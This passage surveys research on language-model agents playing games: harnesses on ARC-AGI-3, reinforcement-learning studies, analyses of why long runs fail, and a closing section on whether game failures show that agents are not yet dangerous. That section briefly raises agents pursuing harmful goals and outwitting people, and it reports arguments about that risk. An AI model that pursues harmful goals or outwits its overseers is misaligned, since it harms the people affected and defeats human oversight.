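It isn't always clear whether a harness is specific to a task. On ARC-AGI-3's first day, Symbolica announced a score of 36% on the public games with Opus 4.6, when leading models were scoring below 1% on the official leaderboard. Its harness had one main agent and four helpers to explore, form theories, test them and solve the level. In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv relayed the developers' claim that the harness wasn't specific to ARC. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to the prompts.

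Later results suggest that both sides were partly right. Fox and colleagues rescored Symbolica's runs at 39.0% and got 42.4% from the same model with PRO-LONG, which has no helpers and a prompt of about 30 lines. A simple log and the ability to run code were enough to match the elaborate harness. But PRO-LONG's prompt also includes advice about these games, with a note that most limit the number of moves and a suggestion to look for connected squares of the same colour. The agent without the log received the same advice, so the advice does not explain the log's benefit, but the total score still reflects some human help.

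General tools alone didn't guarantee a good score either. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists a 5.2% score from May 2026 for OpenClaw, a general harness with memory and code execution. OpenClaw and PRO-LONG may have used different models, so the gap between their scores doesn't show which harness is better. Most scores on that leaderboard are also self-reported, and ARC Prize rarely checks them, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

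According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, official runs use one of two harnesses. One carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, and the other preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. The rule for official scores therefore allows general help with memory but excludes help with particular games.

Even general help can later become part of the model or of the service that runs it. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts this for the best harness ideas, citing chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Outsiders first applied the technique to GPT-3, and OpenAI eventually built it into o1. The memory system that GPT-6 Astra used in Portal may be another case, since it does much the same job as PRO-LONG. So even when Astra plays without an outside harness, OpenAI probably provides some of what people used to build around a model.

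*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) examines theoretically whether a model could learn to do without its harness. The model and harness together act as a teacher for a second model the same size as the first. In one simple case, the second model can learn to match the teacher, so the harness in that case wasn't making up for a model that was too small.

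Studies outside games suggest that the harness matters more for some tasks than for others. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), where language models control a robot arm, a better harness raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 30% to 65% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 65% to 77%, narrowing the gap between them from 35 points to 12. *RIFT* (2026), which has agents rebuild interactive simulations as code, found a much smaller effect. GPT-6 Astra scored between 39.7 and 43.8 with three harnesses, and even with just a command line it scored far above two weaker models. A likely reason for the difference is that the robot harness supplied control of the arm, which the models lacked, while models that write code well can make most of their own tools for a programming task.

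The share of the reverse transfer gap due to the harness varies. In NetHack's opening, changing the action interface improved performance about as much as switching from a small model to GPT-5. In Pokémon, Jev's harness was responsible for nearly all of the progress, while Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed with almost no help.

A practical way to judge a harness is by what its developer would have to replace for a different game. PRO-LONG would need some new advice in its prompt, CodeHack would need new skills, and Jev would need a new guide and new code to read the game's memory. The more a person has to replace, the weaker the original score is as evidence of how the agent would cope without that person. The model may also be able to make the replacements itself. PRO-LONG's agents wrote their own simulators for unfamiliar games, and such programs are the agent's work even if they look just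 like a harness that a person wrote.

The log raised the scores of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 by 15.7 to 21.0 points, so better models still benefited from it, at least up to Fable 5. This fits the view that memory tools are part of an agent, much as notebooks are part of how capable people work. But these results come from the public games, which some of the models may have seen in training and which Fox and colleagues could study while they wrote the prompt. ARC Prize keeps other games hidden, and testing PRO-LONG on those would better show whether it is as general as it looks.

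## Experiments that train language models on games

Nearly all the language models in the comparisons so far played games they had not trained on, while the specialists had trained almost entirely on the games they played. If lack of practice explains the reverse transfer gap, reinforcement learning on a game should close the gap on that game. Training might also make a model better at games it hasn't practised, which would be more valuable because nobody can train a model on every situation in advance.

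### Knowing the right move and making it

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) studied the gap between knowing and doing that had appeared in BALROG's NetHack games, using a much simpler game, the multi-armed bandit. The player has a row of buttons, and each gives a random reward around its own hidden average. With 50 presses, a good player tries all the buttons and then concentrates on the best ones.

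A standard algorithm for this game, called UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each button a value. In its usual form,

value = average reward so far + c × √(ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses, n is the number of times the player has pressed this button, and c sets how much the player explores. The second term is large for buttons with few presses. An untried button counts as infinitely valuable, so the algorithm presses everything once.

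Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out this algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. The model identified the right button in its reasoning 87% of the time (the paper's detailed breakdown adds up to 90%). In 64% of these cases, it then pressed the "greedy" button instead, the one with the highest value among those it had already tried. It pressed the right button in only about 24% of these cases.

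Once a player has tried every button, the greedy choice and the right choice are the same, so the experiment mostly measured reluctance to try new buttons. With ten buttons, the 27B model tried six or seven on average, and it had almost stopped trying new ones after ten presses. The 2B version tried four and tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action had given low rewards.

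Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B versions by reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning before each press, and training reinforced the reasoning and presses that earned more reward. On bandits with new payouts, both models lost less reward than before. The 2B model now tried about half of the ten buttons, and about 70% when the researchers added a bonus for trying a new one. In tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, its average result against a random player rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing.

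Training helped small models act better, but nobody trained the 27B model whose gap the study had measured. A simpler fix, making the models try every button once at the start, also worked well. They then chose nearly as well as the algorithm, so they could use information about the buttons but were bad at collecting it.

### Practice on the game itself

In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) used a longer game, Super Mario Land. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images, on five of its levels. At each step, the model received one screenshot, described it, reasoned and chose up to two buttons. The reward was the distance Mario moved to the right.

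Before training, the 8B model got about 12% of the way through a level on average. After training, it got 65% of the way. Much larger models without this training did far worse. GPT-5.4 got 13% of the way, and GLM-4.6V, the best of the untrained models, got 22%.

The model's prior knowledge also helped it learn. On part of the first level, an ordinary network trained from scratch needed about twice as much play to reach a similar standard, even after the researchers had cut its choices from 22 button combinations to eight. This comparison measures only the amount of play, and a language model needs far more computation for each decision.

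Popular methods for training language models on maths problems did poorly here, apparently because they couldn't isolate which of a hundred or more decisions had led to a good result. Shi and colleagues made learning stable by adding a small network that estimates the reward still to come, like the one the Pokémon Red agents use. The model also sometimes confused Mario with his enemies, so they first trained it to imitate OpenAI's o3 on about 5,000 frames from walkthrough videos.

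Training can also narrow a model's play, making it more reliable at solutions it could already find while it loses others. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Sokoban with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed fell from 47.3% to 34.0%.

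Chen and colleagues blame the unfamiliar way the game state is written. They measured the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options it chooses among when predicting text. The model's perplexity was 164, while guessing at random among the seven symbols a Sokoban square can hold would give 7.

Their remedy, called SPA, teaches the model how the game behaves before rewarding it for winning. The model plays some games, each time describing the current state, making a plan and predicting the next state. Software replaces its descriptions and predictions with the true states, and the model trains on the corrected text. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows. The states also include the coordinates of important objects, so Chen and colleagues tested the effect of coordinates alone. These are the success rates for the 1.5B model:

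| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 22.1% | 0.0% |
| The same, with coordinates | 52.7% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
| SPA | 59.8% | 70.9% | 59.6% |

In FrozenLake, where the player crosses an icy grid without falling into holes, learning to predict produced most of the gain. In Sokoban, most of the gain came from adding coordinates, which is a change to the harness. SPA also needs a game that reveals its true state. When the model trained on its own guesses about the state instead, it scored 39.2% on Sokoban, worse than with coordinates alone. Each figure comes from a single training run.

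### Small networks that explore for a large one

*Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models fail at unfamiliar games mainly because learning by trial and error requires too much computation. Its method, SCOUT, first trains a separate network of about 10,000 parameters to play the game by reinforcement learning on an ordinary processor. Software then converts records of the trained network's games into text. The language model learns to imitate these games, then practises by reinforcement learning.

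Wang and colleagues tested SCOUT on six tasks, including Sokoban, Sudoku, 2048 and a small Rubik's Cube scrambled by one to three turns. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 0.18 without training and 0.38 after reinforcement learning alone. With SCOUT, it averaged 0.73 after imitation and 0.86 after its own practice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training on the tasks, scored 0.60. SCOUT also cut GPU time on the hardest cube task from 24 hours to 9.6.

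The better kind of small network averaged 0.83 by itself, so the language model only slightly outperformed a teacher about 300,000 times smaller. The language model's advantage was that it could learn several of the games. A 3B model trained with SCOUT on five of the tasks averaged 0.91, compared with 0.37 when it was trained on them one after another without the small networks.

The language model could also outperform a weak teacher. Wang and colleagues trained it on examples from a half-trained network that solved 34% of the hardest cubes, and after reinforcement learning it solved 60%. With reinforcement learning alone, it solved 14%. The examples probably gave it early successes to learn from, as the scripts did for Heatz's networks in the Pokémon Emerald race.

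Heatz passed knowledge in the opposite direction, from a language model to small networks. The better direction probably depends on whether the language model already has useful knowledge of the game. Heatz's language model had extensive knowledge of Pokémon, but Qwen2.5-3B could hardly solve a cube two turns from finished.

### How far the gains spread

Training on one version of a task usually carries over to other versions. After training on cubes scrambled by three turns, a SCOUT model solved 45% of those scrambled by five. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), training a 7B model on easy web-shopping tasks raised its success rate on hard ones by 60 percentage points.

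Models improve much less in environments they weren't trained on. Xi and colleagues trained 3B and 7B models on one of five environments at a time: shopping, answering questions with a search engine, household chores, Minecraft recipes and BabyAI. Scores in the trained environment rose by 15 to 79 points, while the average change in the other four ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Some individual scores fell much more. For example, training the 7B model on BabyAI cut its shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3.

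Chen and colleagues found that training a model on Sokoban with SPA did not help it play FrozenLake, although the games look similar and both involve moving in four directions on a small grid. The trained model solved 15.9% of FrozenLake games, compared with 17.2% for the untrained model.

The Mario model did somewhat better, improving by 41.5% on levels it hadn't trained on and by 23.1% on Super Mario Bros., a related game. These gains are modest next to its more than fivefold improvement on the training levels. But on those levels, it improved by only 32% when it started from points the researchers had picked by hand, so much of the fivefold improvement may depend on starting each level in the usual place.

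The most encouraging results for a single game come from *LMGAME-BENCH*, in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on simplified versions of Sokoban or Tetris:

| Test | Untrained | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, small board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, drawn as a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Web shopping | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
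| School maths | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

The model trained on Sokoban gained more on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, than on Sokoban itself, which would be surprising if it had mainly learned to push boxes. It may partly have learned to reason in the required answer format. In a later presentation of *LMGAME-BENCH*, the researchers said that changing the format alone changed scores a lot before any training. But on the grid version of Blocksworld, the trained models beat the untrained one in both formats, so format can't explain all of the gain. Training on school maths also improved Tetris scores, which is hard to attribute to better spatial reasoning.

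*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B on several games at once. The model played against itself in tic-tac-toe and a tiny form of poker, and alongside itself in a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints.

For each turn, the training method calculates

A = R − average R for players in the same role,

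where R is the reward from that turn to the end of the game. A positive A makes the model more likely to repeat what it did. The average is specific to the role because the first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, and a common average would give their moves credit for wins that came from moving first.

For each game, Yuan and colleagues tested the model on a harder, related one. It improved by 28.7% in a larger version of poker and by 22.9% in a larger version of Hanabi. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe improved at Connect Four, which is similar, but also at the small version of Hanabi, which has little in common with either.

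The benefits outside games were smaller. The model trained on all three games averaged 62.8% on seven maths and question-answering tests, up from 60.7%, but its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 39.4% to 34.9%. The largest gain Yuan and colleagues report is 10 points on the maths competition AIME, or three more problems out of 30, when several copies of the model worked together.

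For transfer beyond games, variety in the training games may matter more than skill at any one of them. *GlyphBench* trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks. The model's average score on new instances of those tasks rose from 0.01 to 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its score also rose from 56.0% to 63.5% on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and reasoning problems that don't require playing through a game. Training on maths with the same method gave 62.3%, and training on code gave 59.0%. The lead of game training over maths training is small enough that another training run might reverse it, and tests on competition maths and software repair were inconclusive.

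Games don't have to be realistic to be useful for training. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that training on Sokoban helped models more in a simulated science laboratory than training on household chores did, although the chores look more like laboratory work. The study found that environments produced broader gains when they had more information in each state and required more planning. It also found that imitation training before reinforcement learning helps models keep old skills but makes them generalise worse to areas the examples leave out. SCOUT and SPA both include an imitation stage, so their high scores on trained games may come with worse performance on other tasks.

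### Learning the harness instead of the game

Sometimes the gains don't carry over even within the same game. *Playing with Fire*, a 2026 study of Hanabi, used three harnesses that differed in how much information they gave the model and how much it had to work out. A 4B model improved greatly with the two harnesses it trained on, which supplied plenty of information, but not with another that required basic knowledge of Hanabi. Further training on one harness could also make the model worse with another it had already trained on.

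A 120B model that played Hanabi better before training got nearly the same training, and its gains transferred to every harness it hadn't trained on. The researchers conclude that training transfers only if the model is already competent at the game. A model that doesn't understand Hanabi can still earn reward by learning how to respond to one harness's hints, which doesn't help when the hints change.

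The 4B model benefited from a harder exercise, in which it trained on 10,000 problems that required it to reconstruct what each player could know about the cards. Its card tracking still didn't transfer directly between harnesses, but on difficult logic problems unrelated to Hanabi, its chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose from 15% to 37%, and then to 61% after more training on Hanabi. When the model later trained on tracking cards and judging moves together, it also needed only about half as many steps to reach the original model's level of reward.

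### Missing practice or missing learning during play

The results in Mario, Sokoban and the cube support the explanation that the gap comes from a lack of practice. So does CodeHack, where reinforcement learning brought a 4B model to about the same level as GPT-5 in NetHack. Language models can learn these games, but a model that needs separate training for each game has closed the gap by becoming a specialist.

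People learn an unfamiliar game while playing it, but a language model can do so only through its context and notes. Xi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found poor transfer, which suggests that practice taught their models habits for one environment rather than a way to work out new ones. The untrained Gemma models failed to try new buttons, and mid-2026 models did not improve over 30 playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers. Both results are more direct evidence that models have trouble learning during play.

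The bandit experiment also shows that the two explanations overlap. Each test bandit had new payouts, so the model had to discover the best button within 50 presses, and reinforcement learning made it better at doing so. Practice can therefore improve learning during play, at least in a very small game. To test whether this holds in larger games, researchers could train a model on many games, let it play an unfamiliar one repeatedly, and measure how much it improves from the first attempt to the last.

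Most of the trained models in these experiments have between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and they may fail in ways that larger models don't. In *GlyphBench*, the untrained Qwen3.8-27B beat the untrained 4B model by an average of 0.44 across 303 game tasks. Training raised the 4B model's result by only 0.31 on its 100 tasks. The sets of tasks differ and the larger model is also newer, but starting with a better model can evidently improve results as much as a lot of training.

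Among these experiments, the Hanabi study is the best evidence that training generalizes further in larger models. The largest model in any of them has 120 billion parameters. But the two models in the Hanabi study differed in their skill at the game as well as in size. Training a small model that already plays Hanabi well, and then changing its harness, would show whether skill or size matters.

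## Why long runs break down

A final score doesn't show whether an agent misread the screen, lost track of its plan or never looked in the right place. Finding out requires reading the record of the whole run, which can be hundreds of pages long. Several studies did this in 2025 and 2026, often using another language model for most of the reading. Few of their tasks were commercial games, but the agents' failures resembled Claude's when it circled Silph Co.

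### Sticking to the first idea

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three environments with hidden rules. In one, the agent moves over a board of letters and has to work out how each of five letters changes its score or energy. In another, it breeds alien organisms to discover how they inherit colour, size and shell shape. In the third, it has to work out five unknown transformations applied to pairs of letter sequences. The agents could take notes and run Python, and a typical run had more than 60 tool calls.

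People scored 26.5 out of 100 on average and the best model scored 14.3, so people also missed most of the rules. People's averages in the three environments were 25.9, 24.3 and 47.5. These combine to 26.5 if 17, 14 and 2 people took part, so the 47.5 for the breeding task probably comes from only two people.

Luo and colleagues read the agents' runs and sorted the failures into eight types, such as loops, settling on an answer too early, forgetting, and experiments that change several things at once. They trace these failures to a lack of basic ability and to what they call in-context locking, where an agent gets stuck on an early assumption or habit.

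In one run, DeepSeek-V3 kept crossing blue organisms with white ones and got blue and white offspring each time. It repeatedly wrote that this confirmed its theory that neither colour fully dominates the other. Blue fully dominates white, and the lack of mixed-colour offspring should have counted against the theory.

It is less clear how common locking is. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the failures, and Luo and colleagues do not report how often its labels matched a person's. Gemini was also one of the models they tested. As further evidence of locking, they report that GLM-4.5's output became more predictable as a run went on. But output would also become more predictable if the agent wrote every report in the same format or had found the answer.

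They also varied the number of hidden rules on the letter board to test whether length itself is the problem. GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% with one rule to 5.6% with five, and they conclude that long horizons are the main bottleneck. However, the score is the share of the rules that the agent found. If each level had 32 runs, as in their other tests of this model, GLM-4.5 found 11 rules in total at the one-rule level and 9 at every other level. Its score therefore fell mostly because there were more rules to find, and it didn't find more of them even though it made nearly twice as many tool calls with five rules as with one.

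### Making easy tasks longer

HORIZON, a benchmark that Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, released in April 2026, varies length more directly. It starts with short tasks and makes them longer by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet produced 3,132 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. (Some captions in the paper name older models instead.)

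Success fell sharply once tasks passed a certain length, which differed between domains. With the robot arms, the GPT model's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7% over four increasing task lengths. If these lengths were one to four equally hard tasks with independent errors, the model would have succeeded 74% of the time at the longest (0.926^4). Joining tasks evidently creates new ways to fail. For example, one plan sent an arm to grasp a second cube while it was still holding the first.

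The models also had to write the entire plan for the robot arms in advance, so they couldn't see an action go wrong and correct it. It's therefore unsurprising that 95% of the failures there were classified as planning errors.

A language model sorted the failed runs into seven categories: planning errors, misunderstood instructions, trouble with the environment, false assumptions, limited memory, forgetting a constraint that is still in the context, and early errors that build up. To check these labels, two experts labelled 40 failed runs. The usual measure of agreement is

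κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.61, and the judge's agreement with one human annotator was 0.84. That is reasonable support for the common categories. But 40 runs can include only a few examples of the rare ones, and the judge may have matched one person's way of reading the categories.

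Planning errors were the most common type of failure for both models, making up 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. Limited memory accounted for 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2% of Claude's. Wang, Bai and colleagues also call forgetting a dominant problem, but by their own totals it accounts for at most 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's.

The judge almost never chose the category for early errors that build up, but such errors may not be rare. If an agent makes a bad plan and then follows it for forty steps, a judge may label the failure a planning error.

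### First mistakes and missed warnings

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger collection of 2,518 runs in software repair, computer use and scientific data analysis, in which people marked the mistakes step by step. After the first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one.

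Rahman and colleagues also asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each run. The best model found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. This result is a reason for caution about any study that uses a language model to read runs, although naming the general type of failure is easier than finding the exact step.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the full transcripts of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The first fault typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. This suggests that many of these agents had the information they needed. But the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence and succeed.

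Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

Clear error messages help agents recover from mistakes. In the survival game of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but left out details and later stages of a task when nothing prompted them. Pokémon gives few such prompts. For example, a player who walks past the Card Key gets no message about it.

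### Exploring, exploiting and controlling

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, counted errors by a fixed rule instead of using a judge. Their agents move around a grid, seeing only a small part of it at a time. Some squares hold tasks, which the agent has to complete in a certain order. The tasks have arbitrary symbols for names, so general knowledge doesn't help.

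At each step, software lists the useful destinations, which are unvisited squares at the edge of the known area and known tasks that are ready to complete. A move that doesn't bring the agent closer to any of them is an error. To catch agents that wander between two equally distant destinations, the software also calculates

S = c + m + n,

where c is the number of loops the agent has closed since it last made progress, and m and n count how often it has used the same path or square beyond two times. If there are several destinations, a move that raises S is an error too.

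An error counts as an exploration error if the agent needed to find something new, and as an exploitation error if it needed to use something it had already found. If either would have been reasonable, the error counts as both.

Across 13 models, exploration errors accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rates, and exploitation errors for less than 1%. This is partly a result of the test's design, since an agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time, so these small maps are no longer difficult for the best models.

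In a second experiment, the harness kept a list of visited squares and known tasks. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration errors fell by more than four-fifths. The percentages fit 17 and 25 successes in 27 runs. Many of the exploration errors therefore came from poor record-keeping, with the agent searching places it had already seen.

Even with better records, agents would still sometimes fail to explore. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models searching for the highest point on a hidden landscape often settled near a lower peak and spent most of their remaining attempts there. Simple programs that first searched widely and then concentrated on the best area did better. The Gemma models' tendency to avoid untried buttons, described in the previous section, is a similar weakness.

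Even an agent that knows where to go may be unable to get there. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play seven Atari games in which rewards are rare. For each decision, the model received four frames and a list of actions. The table compares its scores with those of Rainbow, a specialist reinforcement-learning agent, at different points in Rainbow's training.

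| Game | GPT-4o | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 25 million steps | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 544 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | −158 | −26 | −7 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | −1,000 | 503 | 1,573 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 600 | 681 | 2,093 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 0 | 8 | 1,513 | 1,188 |

In Gravitar, GPT-4o identified its ship and an enemy, fired, and quickly scored. In Montezuma's Revenge it correctly identified that it should fetch the key, and in Pitfall it identified that it should jump over the pit, but it repeatedly mistimed its moves. In Venture, by contrast, it couldn't identify which object on the screen was its own character.

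GPT-4o was already an old model in 2025, but the harness may also have contributed to its poor control in the Atari games. The prompt included nothing about the model's earlier attempts, so it couldn't learn from a mistimed jump. A year later, GPT-6 Astra managed the difficult falls in Portal when it had exact coordinates and the game paused while it planned.

### A calculation of errors and recoveries

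These studies describe many kinds of mistakes, all of which matter more in longer games. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate why.

Suppose a game takes 10,000 actions and a single wrong one ruins it. An agent that gets each action right 99.9% of the time would succeed with probability

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005%.

To have an even chance of success, an agent could make no more than about one error in 14,000 actions. By this calculation, even a very reliable agent seems almost certain to fail at long games.

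Real games allow recovery. Let e be the chance per step that an agent on track goes off track, and r the chance per step that an agent off track gets back. Over a long run, it must go off track about as often as it comes back. If x is the share of time on track, then

x × e = (1 − x) × r, so x = r / (e + r).

If an agent has a 0.01 chance of going off track at each step (e) and, once lost, a 0.001 chance of recovering at each step (r), it stays on track for 100 steps on average and is then lost for 1,000, so it is on track 9% of the time. Either raising r to 0.01 or cutting e to 0.001 would increase this share to 50%, because the share depends only on the ratio of e to r.

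Now suppose that each step off track also has a 0.001 chance of causing death, which ends the game permanently. The table shows what happens to an agent that needs 10,000 steps on track to win, with e fixed at 0.01.

| Recovery chance r | Share of time on track | Average steps to win without permanent death | Chance of winning with permanent death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9% | 110,000 | Practically zero |
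| 0.01 | 50% | 20,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 11,000 | 37% |

In the third column, which resembles Pokémon, all three agents win, but the worst takes ten times as long as the best. In the last column, which is closer to NetHack, the same agents range from almost certain failure to winning more than a third of their games. An agent with r at 0.01 would finish the Pokémon-like game in 20,000 steps but would need thousands of attempts to win the NetHack-like game once.

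This helps explain why language models finished Pokémon in 2025, while the best NetHack run as of 2026 had only reached the early part of the dungeon. Pokémon's fixed map and many walkthroughs also help explain the gap. Models can still win games with permanent death, as they did in Slay the Spire.

### Why noticing matters

Getting back on track takes two things, so r can be split roughly into

r = n × f,

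where n is the chance per step that a lost agent notices something is wrong and f is the chance that its attempted fix works. An agent that always finds the right fix but notices its problem once in 1,000 steps has an r of 0.001. One that notices every tenth step, but whose fixes work only one time in ten, has an r of 0.01 and gets back ten times as fast.

The models' knowledge of a game mostly affects f, but n often seems to be the weaker factor in the transcripts. Knowing how to open every door in Silph Co. may not help an agent that believes its current plan is working. A harness can easily raise n, for example by reporting that the player has stayed within the same ten squares for the last 500 steps.

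Rahman and colleagues also found that their computer-use agents often noticed an error but stayed stuck because the environment gave them too little feedback to correct it. Their software agents tended to miss their own mistakes but recovered more often because the environment exposed them. For example, when a program crashes, it usually reports where. This may be one reason why models that struggled in Pokémon could already do long programming tasks.

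Newer models seem to recover from mistakes better. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares failed runs by an early GPT-4 and a newer model, and reports that the newer one was much more likely to adapt after a mistake than to repeat it. Opus 4.7 also abandons failing approaches more readily, which suggests the same improvement.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats e and r as constants, but they vary. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent's moves became less accurate on larger grids and grids with more obstacles.

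How the chance of failure changes during a task is also uncertain. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that it might be roughly constant, so that an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. In 2026 he concluded that it probably falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. The runs that last longest would mostly be on the easy tasks, so the risk would appear to fall even if it were constant within every task.

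Errors also cluster in particular places. If an agent gets out of 99 difficulties in 10 steps each but needs 10,000 steps for the hundredth, that one difficulty accounts for 91% of the time it spends lost. Similarly, two buildings took up about 70% of the steps in Opus 4.5's playthrough. An average value of r would hide how quickly the agent recovered almost everywhere else.

The step-by-step figures from software repair show another way averages can mislead. A 3.0% chance of error after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one would give e = 0.03 and r = 0.596, and an agent on track 95% of the time. The agent would not necessarily solve 95% of its tasks, because it can return to sensible steps while an earlier mistake still spoils the result, just as a Pokémon player can carefully search the wrong building. Rahman and colleagues therefore count a run as recovered only if the agent goes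 on to solve the task.

False notes make recovery harder over time. An agent may get out of trouble, then read its old note and repeat the mistake. If it bases its next note on the first, the two will agree without being independent evidence. Compaction can make this worse by keeping the false conclusion and dropping the observations that would have contradicted it.

Perception can also fail the same way every time. An agent with an independent 5% chance of recognising a switch on each look would almost certainly recognise it within 100 looks (1 − 0.95^100 is over 99%). But if the agent mistakes the same picture of the switch for decoration every time, looking again doesn't help. It needs a different view of the switch, a tool that detects it another way, or a note describing what a switch looks like.

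## What game results show about general agents and their dangers

An agent that spends weeks failing to pick up a key card doesn't look ready to outwit anyone. For people who worry that AI agents will pursue harmful goals, this may seem reassuring. Written out, the reassurance rests on three premises:

1. To be dangerous in this way, an agent has to act coherently for a long time in unfamiliar settings.
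2. Games measure that ability.
3. Language models fail at games.

The cautious conclusion is that language-model agents aren't dangerous yet, and a bolder one is that current methods of building them will never make them dangerous.

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who studies AI and games, makes the best case for the second and third premises. His conclusion is about general intelligence, and applying it to safety takes a further step. NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA* reports that he worries less about machines taking over than about people handing so much thinking to AI that they leave "very little room for human excellence".

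### Togelius's case

In a 2026 paper, Togelius and his colleagues argue that no existing kind of AI can learn a new game as quickly as a person can. A language model given a game it hasn't seen before faces "almost certain failure", according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*.

NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises why three kinds of AI struggle with unfamiliar games. Reinforcement learners need millions or billions of simulated games, and can still fail afterwards if colours or positions on the screen change. Search programs are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern games and the real world don't provide. Language models learned mainly from text, so they have seen few sequences of game states and actions, and they lack a good way to build up knowledge during long play. When they do finish famous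 games, they often rely on a harness made for that game.

Togelius and his colleagues also explain why the same models can program. They describe coding as a kind of game that has clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from tests, and that models have trained on extensively. This strengthens their case, because they can accept everything language models have achieved in software and still expect the models to fail where feedback is poor.

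In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, Togelius pointed out that a model can write a playable game from one prompt but can't play it. He had just updated an older game benchmark for language models, and NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes him as saying: "They absolutely suck." This is probably the benchmark he helped develop, which Li, Lin and colleagues introduced in *GVGAI-LLM* in August 2025. If so, some of the models he had in mind may be older than those that finished whole games in 2026. He extends the criticism beyond language models in Feedbagel's *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games*, where he says, "We do not have general game AI."

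Togelius and his colleagues propose testing whether a single AI can play and win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on any of them, in about the time a person would take. Passing would be much better evidence of general ability than beating Pokémon, because the games demand many different skills and a developer couldn't easily build a harness for each one.

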